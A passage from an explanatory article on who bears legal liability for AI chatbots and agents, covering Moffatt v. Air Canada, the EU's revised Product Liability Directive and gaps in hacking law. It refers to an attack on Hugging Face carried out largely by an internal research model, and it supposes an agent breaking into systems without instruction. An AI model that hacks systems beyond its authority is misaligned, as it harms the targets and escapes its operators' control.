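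In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for wrong information its chatbot gave a customer. When Jake Moffatt was booking flights after his grandmother's death, the chatbot told him that he could apply for the reduced bereavement fare after buying his ticket. The airline's actual policy, on another page of its website, didn't allow this, and the airline refused to refund the difference. It argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told him. The tribunal rejected this argument, which it said amounted to treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". It found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

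This was a small-claims decision, so it doesn't bind other courts. The chatbot was also a tool by the definition used here, since it only gave information and Moffatt made the booking. But the principle applies fairly easily to agents. Evgeny Zaretskov, security chief at the software company SOFTSWISS, told ITPro that an organisation remains accountable when it uses an agent, because it chose the system, connected it and decided what authority to give it.

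The European Union has gone further for consumers. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. A person who suffers harm has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was negligent. If the technology makes this too difficult to prove, a court can sometimes presume the defect or the causal link. The directive's preamble also addresses Matthias's worry, stating that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

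The new rules apply to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to write them into national law. Until a country does so, victims there generally can't enforce the EU directive directly against a private company.

Even these rules would not have helped Hugging Face. Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for injury, damage to property or loss of data, excluding property and data used only for professional purposes. The directive also covers only products put on the market or into service, and the model behind most of the attack was an internal research system. A company in Hugging Face's position would have to rely on other law, such as negligence, where OpenAI's decision to continue after the 27 June alert would be important evidence. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims over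 AI easier to prove, but decided in 2025 to withdraw it.

Criminal law leaves a clearer gap. Hacking laws generally require that a person intended to enter a system without permission, or at least knew it was happening. Someone who orders an agent to break into a company's systems can meet that requirement. If the agent breaks in without being told to, the business that ran it may have to pay for the damage even though no person committed the crime.
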